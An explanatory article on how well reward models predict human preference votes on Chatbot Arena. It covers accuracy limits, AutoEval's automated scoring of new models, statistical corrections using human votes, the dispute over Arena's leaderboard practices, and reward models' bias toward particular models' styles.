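### How accurate could a forecast be?

People disagree about which answer is better, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be, so an accuracy of 66.6% is less poor than it sounds. Suppose 70 people in 100 would prefer the first of two answers. A forecaster who knew this could do no better than pick the first answer and be wrong 30% of the time. For a whole set of votes, the highest possible accuracy is the average percentage of people in the majority.

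Agreement between two people is lower than this cap. In the example, both choose the first answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree only 58% of the time. A forecaster does better because it can always side with the majority, whereas a randomly chosen person is sometimes in the minority. If two people agree on a share a of the comparisons, the cap lies somewhere between

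a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The cap is at the lower end if people are unanimous about some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if the majority is the same size in every comparison.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people agree. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six language models to 80 two-part questions. When two people both chose a winner, they agreed 81% of the time on the first part and 82% on the second, which puts the cap between about 81% and 90%. With ties included, they agreed 63% and 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

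These figures are probably too high for the PPE votes. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, and people easily agree about such a mismatch. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. The match-ups that Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge were lopsided too. PPE's twenty models, by contrast, were mostly among the best of their time. If two people would agree on 65% of those votes, the cap would be between 65% and 77%, so Athene-RM-70B could be close to the cap or ten points below it. A second round of votes on a sample of the same answers would narrow this range.

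Published agreement rates can also leave out the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with 87% of votes in a sample from Arena, far above the 67.7% for GPT-4o on the PPE votes. But the 87% covers only 1,944 of 3,066 votes, because it excludes the voters' ties and every case in which GPT-4 returned a tie or its verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. A reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score, so its scores produce a winner in close cases too.

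### Training language models with nine reward models

Developers mostly want reward models for training language models, so Frick and colleagues also tested which of these measures predicts how good the trained model will be. They trained nine copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and then had Arena's visitors vote on the results.

The training data came from 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from the Arena votes that the researchers had sampled and cleaned, and 1,000 from tests of knowledge and math. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model scored them all. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the rejected answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank, with the same draw used for all nine reward models. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's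 pairs. The settings were identical, so the copies differed only in which reward model was used to select the pairs.

For six days in September 2024, Arena showed visitors answers from the nine copies and three untrained models for comparison, without revealing which model wrote which answer. The 12,190 votes gave each model an Arena score. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 1216. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178, so the copy would be expected to win about 55% of votes against it. Four copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error, including the one trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the reward model that had done best at ranking the twenty language models.

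Accuracy on the PPE votes was the best predictor of these scores, and rank correlation had almost no relation to them. The published overall figures give a correlation with the final Arena score of 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for rank correlation.

Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it measures each preference separately, while a ranking combines thousands of them. The training method points to a more specific reason. During training, the reward model chose among 16 answers from the same language model, so knowing that GPT-4o generally writes better answers than Llama-3-8B didn't help. But a forecaster needs that knowledge to predict which of those two models people will prefer. The experiment therefore shows only that rank correlation is the wrong measure for choosing a reward model to train with.

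A reward model's accuracy on the kinds of prompt where it did worst, such as coding or math, predicted the final score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers think this is because training exploits any area where a reward model is unreliable. Results on RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, were negatively correlated with the final score among these models. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, uses harder examples, on which reward models score about 20 points lower on average.

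The result comes from only nine reward models and depends heavily on two of them, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which had the highest accuracies and the best final scores. Without them, the correlation between accuracy and final score drops from 0.71 to 0.28. Several members of the PPE team had helped to develop the Athene models. This doesn't affect the blind votes, but repeating the experiment with reward models from other developers would make the finding more convincing. The researchers caution that a different base model, or a method that scores new answers during training, might give different results.

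### Newer reward models on the same votes

The thirteen reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much more accurate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, argue that open reward models had stalled because they had too much in common. Sixteen of the twenty best on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. They collected 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources and checked them in stages. People verified a small part, using search engines and other tools. LLM judges then labelled further pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide, and reward models helped to filter the rest. They trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the final 26 million pairs, all with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

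| Reward model | Accuracy on the PPE votes |
|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 65.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 69.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 79.8% |

These figures can be compared with the earlier ones because older reward models score almost the same in both studies. The smallest new model beats a 2024 model with over a hundred times as many parameters, so the training data evidently matter a lot. The last model in the table was also trained on pairs that the filter had rejected, with the winner and loser swapped.

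The two highest scores may be inflated. The PPE votes have been public since 2024, and Frick and colleagues called leakage into training data "a very real possibility". A training set gathered from so many public sources could contain some of these votes, or other copies of the same conversations. Oddly, the Llama-3.1-8B version scores almost seven points higher than the Qwen3-8B version, which is about the same size and was trained on the same data. Llama may be the better base model, since its version also leads on the six other benchmarks, but memorised test examples could produce the same pattern.

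The score is possible. A forecaster could honestly reach 80% only if two people would agree on at least 68% of the votes, which is plausible even for twenty strong models.

Fresh votes would be a better check, and a few exist. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tested reward models on the Chinese part of the PPE votes and on two new sets of human-labelled pairs, one of writing tasks and one of questions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6% on the PPE votes, 76.3% on the writing tasks and 64.0% on the questions. The older InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 69.4%, 60.3% and 67.8%. The newer model kept its large lead on writing but fell behind on questions. Leakage might explain part of that, but so might the different kinds of prompt, and the researchers describe the evaluation as unfinished.

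*DualEval* (2026) used another 891 Arena votes without ties, divided into coding, math, general and miscellaneous prompts. A public reward model predicted 57% to 71% of the votes correctly, depending on the type of prompt, and a proprietary one 72% to 88%. Over all 891 votes, that works out to 62% and 75%. Both did best on math, but that category had only 120 votes, so the proprietary model's 88% has a margin of error of about six points.

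It is less clear whether the newer reward models also rank language models better. The main comparison by Liu and colleagues reports only accuracy on the PPE votes. Accuracy may not settle the question, since Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had already come close to the voters' ranking with the lowest accuracy of all.

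## Arena's use of a reward model to rank new models

A new language model on Arena normally needs days of voting before it has a reliable score. In 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model in place of voters and produces a score in under an hour. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. The later votes also test whether a reward model can rank language models released after its training ended.

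### How AutoEval works

AutoEval starts with real prompts and answers from the live site. Suppose a visitor asked for a packing list and two existing models answered. AutoEval keeps one answer and replaces the other with the new model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model then scores both answers. If the new model's answer scores 1.7 and the existing model's scores 1.3, the difference is 0.4 and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the new model gets 0.6 of a vote and the existing model gets 0.4.

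These fractional votes then have to become an Arena score. On Arena's scale, a lead of d points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means 64% of votes. Arena's default ratings have controlled for style since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that fits its ratings the same way. The fit estimates how much voters favour longer and more heavily formatted answers and removes that advantage, so the 64% applies when the two models' answers are similar in style.

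AutoEval combines the new model's fractional votes with the human votes on all the other models and fits the usual Bradley-Terry ratings. Leaving style control aside, the new model's rating ends up where the number of wins it implies equals the sum of the fractional votes. If the new model averages 0.55 of a vote against opponents with a score of 1400, its own score is

1400 + 400 log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 1435

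Because Arena chooses the prompts, it can also score a new model on one subject at a time. It uses the same method for vision, code and image generation. For image generation, it trained a separate reward model on more than 3 million choices between pictures.

### The test on later models

Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026, used it to score every new model released after that date, and compared the results with the scores from live voting. The rank correlation was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the margins of error of the live scores. Arena also compared more than 40 models in pairs. AutoEval ranked the better model first more than 90% of the time when the live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

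These differences are small. A model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of votes, and one with a 15-point lead should win 52.2%. Reducing the margin of error to 1.4 percentage points would take about 4,600 decisive votes between two models. Arena considers live voting unable to separate models within 5 points of each other, either. It gives no accuracy figure for gaps between 5 and 10 points.

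The rank correlation is harder to interpret, because Arena does not say which kind it used. With 40 models, a Kendall correlation of 0.98 would mean that only about 8 of the 780 pairs were in the wrong order. A Spearman correlation of 0.98 could mean far more errors. For example, if a ranking placed ten groups of four models in the right order but reversed the order within each group, 60 pairs would be wrong and the Spearman correlation would still be 0.98.

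Either result would be much better than some rankings by LLM judges. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a judge compared each language model with a single reference model. Its rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.43 to 0.54 with Arena's, depending on the reference model, so they put about 71% to 77% of pairs of models in the same order as Arena did. This comparison is rough because the models and prompts were different from AutoEval's.

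Arena does not report what share of individual votes the reward model predicts correctly or how many prompts go into each AutoEval score, figures that would help explain AutoEval's success. It also does not compare AutoEval with a simple guess, such as placing each new model slightly above the same company's previous one.

Arena also tested its own system, and it has a financial interest in the outcome. It sells detailed evaluations to AI companies, a business that had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Still, testing only on models released after the training data ended is a sound method. Outsiders could repeat the test by recording AutoEval scores as they appear and comparing them with the later scores from human votes.

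### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Whether a reward model's errors cancel out depends on which votes it gets wrong. Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 60 of 100 prompts and model B's on the other 40, and two reward models each agree with 65 of those 100 votes. The balanced reward model agrees with 65% of the votes for A and 65% of the votes for B. The skewed one agrees with 50% of the votes for A and 87.5% of the votes for B.

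| Reward model | Picks A where people chose A (60 prompts) | Picks A where people chose B (40 prompts) | Total wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 39 | 14 | 53 |
| Skewed | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The balanced reward model gets the order right but shrinks A's lead. If it agrees with a share a of the votes on each side, and A's true win rate is p, the predicted win rate is

0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

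More prompts make this forecast more reliable. With 100 prompts, chance could easily put B ahead, but with 10,000 the margin of error is about one percentage point and A's lead of 53 to 47 is clear. With the skewed reward model, more prompts only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer, 35%. Differences in skew could also explain why the least accurate reward model on the PPE votes ranked the language models so well.

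Accuracy alone cannot rule out the skewed case. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of comparisons can still misstate a model's win rate by up to 1 − r in either direction. To guarantee the right order for two models 10 Arena points apart, a judge would have to agree with people on more than 99% of comparisons, far more often than people agree with each other. AutoEval's success with such small gaps therefore suggests that its errors were similar for most of the new models and so largely cancelled out.

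Even balanced errors can distort the ranking when only one model's votes come from a reward model. On Arena's scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of 70 points, and a 53% win rate is a lead of 21. If A is new and its opponents have scores of 1400, human votes would give A a score of 1470, but the balanced reward model would give it 1421. An older model with a score of 1440 from human votes would then rank above A, even though people would prefer A.

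Fractional votes prevent this only if the probabilities are right for the particular models. Suppose the balanced reward model gives each of its picks a 65% chance, in line with its overall accuracy. It picks A 53 times and B 47 times, so A gets

53 × 0.65 + 47 × 0.35 = 50.9 votes

That is even fewer than A would get from whole votes. To give A the full 60, the reward model would have to be 74% confident when it picks A and 55% confident when it picks B, since those are the shares of its picks that people agree with. Most AutoEval scores matched the live scores within their margins of error, so Arena's reward model probably shrinks leads less than this one.

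### Corrections from votes on older models

Older language models have human votes, so a forecaster can use them to measure a judge's errors and then correct the new model's score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, do this for LLM judges. They assume that a judge prefers model i's answer to model j's with probability

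σ(c(θᵢ − θⱼ) + h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ))

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the models' Bradley-Terry ratings from human votes, and c is the judge's sensitivity to differences between them. The function h(x) is the extra credit the judge gives an answer for features such as length or formatting.

The same formula can describe a reward model. For the balanced one in the example, h is zero and c is about 0.3. Its predicted win rate of 53% corresponds to a rating difference of 0.12. Dividing by 0.3 gives 0.40, which converts back to a win rate of 60%. If the skewed reward model marks down short answers and A's answers are short, the same bias would appear in h for its judgments of older models, and the forecaster could subtract it.

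On Arena data, this method estimated the scores of new models more accurately than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried. JudgeArena, an earlier alternative, pools human votes and a judge's verdicts in a single Bradley-Terry model, much as AutoEval does.

The correction depends on the judge treating the new model's answers as it treated older answers with the same features. It cannot remove a bias for or against a trait that is unique to the new model and not captured by the features. Zhou and colleagues also prove that collecting more verdicts from the judge cannot make up for having too few human votes on the older models, because those votes set the scale for the new model's score.

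### Corrections from votes on the new model

Votes on the new model itself can correct a systematic error even when nobody knows its cause. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies it to comparisons between language models. Angelopoulos co-founded Arena, but despite its title, the paper is not about Arena's product.

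Suppose people vote on a random 500 prompts out of a very large collection, and the reward model predicts a winner on every prompt. Count a vote or prediction for A as 1 and for B as 0. The estimate of A's win rate is

mean prediction on the prompts without votes + mean of (vote − prediction) on the prompts with votes

The skewed reward model's mean prediction is 0.35. On the 500 prompts with votes, people choose A about 300 times and the reward model picks it about 175 times, so the correction is 125/500, or 0.25. Adding this to the mean prediction gives an estimate of 0.60, which is correct.

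But the votes alone would also have given 0.60 on average, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the corrected forecast. The corrected forecast is noisier because the difference between vote and prediction varies more from prompt to prompt than the vote does. With plain correction, the 500 votes give an estimate only as precise as 417 votes would give on their own.

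The remedy is to give the predictions a weight λ between 0 and 1:

λ × mean prediction + mean of (vote − λ × prediction)

A weight of 0 leaves out the reward model, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With unlimited prompts, the best weight is the covariance of votes and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. For the skewed reward model, this is 0.09 / 0.2275, or about 0.40. The standard error falls to 2.0 percentage points, as if 587 people had voted instead of 500.

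The largest possible gain is a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between votes and predictions. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this if it works only from yes-or-no votes and predictions on randomly chosen prompts.

| Reward model | Predicted win rate for A (true rate 60%) | Worth of 500 votes, plain correction | Worth of 500 votes, best weight |
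|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 53% | 348 | 547 |
| Skewed | 35% | 417 | 587 |

The skewed reward model gets the order wrong when used alone, but it is more useful here because the votes remove its bias and its predictions correlate more closely with those votes.

Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on 16,000 Arena votes between twenty language models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They estimated Bradley-Terry ratings from a small random sample of the votes plus all the judge's verdicts, and repeated this for 250 samples. To correct all the ratings at once, they changed the penalty that the Bradley-Terry fit minimises. The new penalty was the penalty on the sampled human votes, plus λ times the penalty on the judge's verdicts for comparisons outside the sample, minus λ times the penalty on its verdicts for comparisons in the sample. With the best λ, the ratings were as precise as ratings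 from 20% to 25% more human votes alone. Other judges gave gains of 20% to 35%.

Much larger gains are unlikely. If two language models are evenly matched and the reward model has the same accuracy, a, whichever one wins the vote, then ρ is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 75% then gives 500 votes the precision of 667, and reaching the precision of 1,000 takes an accuracy of about 85%. Voters probably disagree too much for any reward model to be that accurate on closely matched models. With the gain in the skewed example, detecting a 10-point lead would still take about 3,900 votes, down from 4,600.

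Dorner and colleagues also prove that using a judge can at most double the value of each vote when the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model succeeds. This limit matters most for exam questions, where a new model may be right more often than its judge. It seldom applies on Arena, where success means winning a vote and most strong models win not much more than half of their votes. Still, the gains were modest when Dorner and colleagues examined votes between six chatbots with GPT-4 as the judge. The value of a vote came close to doubling for some chatbots but never fully doubled.

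The basic method also assumes that the votes come from a random sample of prompts and pairs of models. A voting site may instead choose its next pairs based on earlier votes, to settle uncertain ranks sooner. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to that case. None of this can help AutoEval with a new model that has no votes yet.

### Changing preferences, ties and closer models

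Arena lists several difficulties in keeping its reward model accurate, including that people's expectations change. It therefore trains the model on both older votes, which are plentiful, and recent ones. Chen and colleagues found that the change shows mainly in "both are bad" verdicts. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who began voting later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

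Harsher verdicts can still affect the ratings if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie. In fourteen pairs of models with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of these verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Suppose neither model in a pair changed, and the stronger one won 60% of the remaining votes in both years. If each "both are bad" vote counted as half a win for each model, the stronger model's lead would fall from 59 rating points to 54.

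Ordinary ties are a problem too. Arena has usually counted a tie as half a win for each side, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain. A more elaborate approach from the 1960s, the Rao-Kupper model, assumes that people call a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold η. If d is the difference between two models' ratings, then

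P(win) = σ(d − η) and P(loss) = σ(−d − η)

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. With d = 0.4 and η = 0.5, the stronger model wins 47.5% of votes, loses 28.9% and ties 23.6%. Adding half the ties to its wins gives 59.3%, almost the same as σ(0.4), so the simpler rule loses little in this example.

Ameli and colleagues found that neither Rao-Kupper nor a similar model from 1970 fits Arena's ties well, with errors of more than 10%, because one threshold for ties cannot suit every pair of language models. Letting the threshold vary by pair reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Reward models have another problem with ties, because people may call a tie when both answers are excellent or when both are poor. Training that counts a tie as half a win for each side pulls the two scores together in both cases and loses this distinction.

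Language models are also getting closer to each other in quality. Arena says that obvious failures are becoming less common, so its reward model has to detect finer differences. Systematic errors also matter more when models are close. An error of one percentage point in a win rate shifts a model's score by about 7 points, which can reverse the order of two models that are 5 points apart but not two that are 50 points apart.

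Long conversations and programming tasks add complications. A vote at the end of a conversation may reflect something the model wrote several turns earlier. For code, people may care whether the program works, how well written it is, and how the result looks on screen.

### The dispute over Arena's votes

AutoEval's test measures how well a reward model predicts Arena's ratings, so the quality of those ratings matters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They combined data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 language models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

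Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names and then publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. Each version's score depends partly on quality and partly on luck, so the highest of many scores will tend to be too high.

To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated private testing, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The first gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about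 65 points, and the second about 27 points, so the simulation is weak evidence of actual gains without data on how much real versions differ.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (Arena's name at the time) estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new people vote on the released model. The 11-point estimate is plausible if the versions are equally good. Chance typically moves a score from 3,000 decisive votes by about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores would on average be about 14 points too high. Ties would reduce this somewhat. Larger gains would require versions that differ in quality, and then part of the gain would come from picking a better model, as LMArena points out.

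LMArena also replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It promised to mark a company's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Willison, who writes a blog about AI, was unconvinced by Arena's first replies on social media, which did not address the incentive for companies to submit dozens of models and publish only the highest score.

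LMArena notes that the margins of error for Cohere's identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap between them could easily be chance. That is true, but it also supports the criticism, because a company that submits the same model twice gets two chances to be lucky. The gap also suggests that the live scores AutoEval has to match can be noisy. AutoEval chose the better model every time when live scores differed by more than 15 points. It could hardly have done so if those scores were as noisy as the ones for Cohere's copies, so the scores in Arena's test presumably came from many more votes.

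Some companies also get more of Arena's data than others, which could help them train models that do well on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 29.7% had gone to 83 models with openly published weights combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment does not show a gain in human votes. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

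Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its score from older prompts and opponents, and that score may not be comparable with scores from current ones. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

The order of closely ranked models is fragile even when the ranking is fair. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes can change the top of the ranking. It would be unreasonable to fault a reward model for missing the exact order of the top few models when so few votes decide it.

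AutoEval could make the problem with private testing worse. Arena suggests using it to choose the most promising models from a large pool before live voting begins, and a company could test far more versions this way than with human voters. LMArena's defence of private testing was that luck fades as new people vote, but a reward model repeats its systematic errors, so a version chosen for its high AutoEval score would keep any unfair advantage until people had voted on it.

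## Reward models that favour the style of particular language models

A reward model scores only text, but it can still unfairly favour a language model by scoring that model's writing style too highly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this and several other biases. Four are recent models built on Llama or Qwen language models: three from Skywork-Reward-V2 and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023.

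### Measuring style

Given a prompt and an answer, a language model can compute how likely it would have been to write exactly that answer, whoever actually wrote it. Fein and colleagues take the logarithm of this probability for a language model m and divide it by the answer's length in bytes:

s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

They count bytes because language models split text into tokens differently, so a figure per token would not be comparable between them.

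A plain, predictable answer is likely under every language model, so a high value alone says little about m's style. The researchers therefore used a panel of ten language models and subtracted the median value for the other nine:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s(x, y) over the other nine models

If an answer's value is −0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and the median for the others is −0.60, the difference is +0.10, so the answer is more typical of Qwen2.5-7B than of the rest of the panel.

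The test used 2,400 prompts from real chatbot users, each with two answers from a pool of 24 language models. For each reward model and panel member, Fein and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the reward model's score and Δs over all 4,800 answers. A positive correlation means the reward model tends to give higher scores to text typical of that panel member. The table shows six of the ten panel members, with margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03.

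| Style of | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
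| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.37 and average about 0.1 in absolute value. Squaring them shows that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average and 14% at most. The correlations stayed significant when the researchers changed the panel, used the mean instead of the median, or divided by tokens or characters.

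Even if likeness to a favoured style explains only 1% of the variance in reward scores, it can matter when comparing language models. Suppose model A's answers are on average one standard deviation above the mean in their likeness to that style, and model B's are one below. If likeness and score have a correlation of 0.1, A's scores will be about 0.2 standard deviations higher than B's. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the gap is 0.4, and testing on more prompts would not shrink it. A gap of that size turns an even match into a predicted win rate of about 60% for A, or a 70-point lead on Arena's scale.

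### Style or quality

Some of the correlation could be due to answer quality, though that example treats all of it as bias. If Qwen2.5-7B writes better answers than most of the panel, text typical of it will tend to be better too, so even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation.

All five reward models correlate most strongly with Qwen2.5-7B, but this is weak evidence that they agree about quality. DeBERTa came out the year before Qwen2.5, so its training data cannot have led it to favour that model's style. However, it finds the best of four answers on *RewardBench 2* only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its scores rise steeply with length. Its correlation with Qwen2.5-7B may therefore reflect some surface feature. Three of the other four reward models share their training data, so their agreement is not much stronger evidence than a single result.

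Other rows of the table are harder to explain by quality. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a correlation of −0.12 with the style of Gemma-2-9B, while Skywork-Llama-8B has a correlation of +0.05. Both reward models scored the same answers, and both do well on RewardBench 2. Random errors would pull a correlation toward zero but would not reverse it, so at least one of the two must be rewarding something other than quality. Both are built on Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference probably comes from their training.

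The measure also mixes answers to different prompts, whose scores are not strictly comparable. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all answers about code, and Qwen2.5-7B predicts code better than the rest of the panel does. The reward model's scores would then correlate with Qwen2.5-7B's advantage in prediction, even if style made no difference between two answers to the same prompt. Pooling prompts had a large effect on Fein and colleagues' own results for length. With 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, the correlation between score and length had an average absolute value of 0.32 when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.10 within prompts.

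Human votes could separate bias from quality. One could fit

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + b[Δs_m(x, y₁) − Δs_m(x, y₂)])

to votes on pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the scores already give the style of m the credit that voters give it, b will be zero. A negative b would mean that the reward model overrates that style. Fein and colleagues compare style only with scores, so their correlations put no figure on the bias itself.

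### Reward models and their own relatives

RewardBench 2 accounts for answer quality differently, by comparing reward models with each other. It uses each reward model to rank eight language models' answers to each of 977 prompts. It compares ranks rather than scores because different reward models score on different scales. Since every reward model ranks the same answers, the paper can test whether reward models built on Qwen rank Qwen's answers higher than other reward models do.

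Some reward models show a small but statistically significant preference for answers from the family of language models they were built on. These include reward models built on Llama and on Tulu, a family of models that the Allen Institute developed from Llama. The pattern remained when the researchers looked separately at reward models trained on different sets of preferences. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu preferences, which include answers written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher.

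This is better evidence of bias than a plain correlation, but it is not conclusive. Reward models built on Qwen were also especially good at the benchmark's math questions. Qwen models are strong at math, so these reward models might favour them because they recognise good math answers that other reward models miss.

The table from Fein and colleagues shows little sign of the same effect. The Skywork reward models share their training data but are built on different language models, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the base model. Skywork-Qwen-8B is built on Qwen3-8B and has a correlation of 0.06 with that model's style, compared with 0.08 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Of all five reward models, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B has the lowest correlation with the style of its own base model. The two studies do not contradict each other, because a text's likelihood under a model is different from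 whether the model wrote it. But any preference for related models is evidently weak enough to disappear under a different measure.

RewardBench 2 found that reinforcement learning worked much less well when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different lineages. Developers therefore have a reason to train with a reward model from their own model's lineage. If they then use the same reward model to compare the trained model with rivals from other lineages, the comparison may slightly favour their own model.

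### Bias measured against votes

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) checked for favouritism by comparing judges' scores with human preferences. Eight reward models and ten LLM judges scored the answers of 63 language models to 500 hard prompts. Each LLM judge used four sets of instructions, and each version counted as a separate judge, making 48 with the reward models. The human preferences came from Arena votes on hard English prompts, which gave win rates for 968 pairs of models.

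For each pair, they counted how often one model's answer scored higher than the other's. Many of the resulting win rates were more extreme than the human ones. Gera and colleagues describe this with a curve that turns a human win rate w into the win rate expected from the judge. The curve is the cumulative beta distribution with both of its parameters set to a number α, which they call decisiveness. When α is 1, the judge's win rates match the human ones. When α is 2, the curve is

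3w² − 2w³

so a model that wins 80% of human votes should win about 90% of the judge's comparisons. With an α of 5 it should win 98%.

All eight reward models exaggerated the differences between language models' win rates, with values of α from 1.39 to 2.49. For the LLM judges, α ranged from 0.60 to 5.49. Gera and colleagues suggest that voters' differing tastes make human win rates less extreme, or that judges rely on shortcuts to recognise strong models. Counting wins instead of averaging probabilities also contributes to the exaggeration.

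In the earlier example of a balanced reward model, errors spread evenly over the votes for both models shrank the stronger model's lead. When a reward model exaggerates that lead, its errors mostly favour the stronger model. This distorts win rates but doesn't change which model ranks higher, and it can help because fewer prompts are needed to see which model is ahead. A forecaster who wants accurate win rates could fit α on older models, then invert the fitted curve to correct the predictions for new ones.

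Gera and colleagues measure a judge's bias toward a particular language model after accounting for this exaggeration. They take the judge's win rate for the model against each opponent, subtract the win rate that the curve predicts from human votes, and average the differences over the opponents. Suppose a model wins 50%, 60% and 70% of human votes against three opponents. For a reward model with an α of 2, the curve predicts 50%, 65% and 78%. If the reward model's win rates for the model are 60%, 75% and 88%, its bias toward that model is about 10 percentage points.

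The standard deviation of this bias across all the language models, called δ, measures how unevenly a judge treats them. The table gives the results for the reward models. "Rank correlation" is Kendall's correlation with the ranking from human votes.

| Reward model | Rank correlation | Decisiveness (α) | Spread of bias (δ), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 1.84 | 8.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.78 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
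| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.77 | 1.39 | 7.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.76 | 1.84 | 9.2 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.72 | 1.90 | 9.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.71 | 2.35 | 11.3 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.71 | 2.30 | 11.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.63 | 2.49 | 13.8 |

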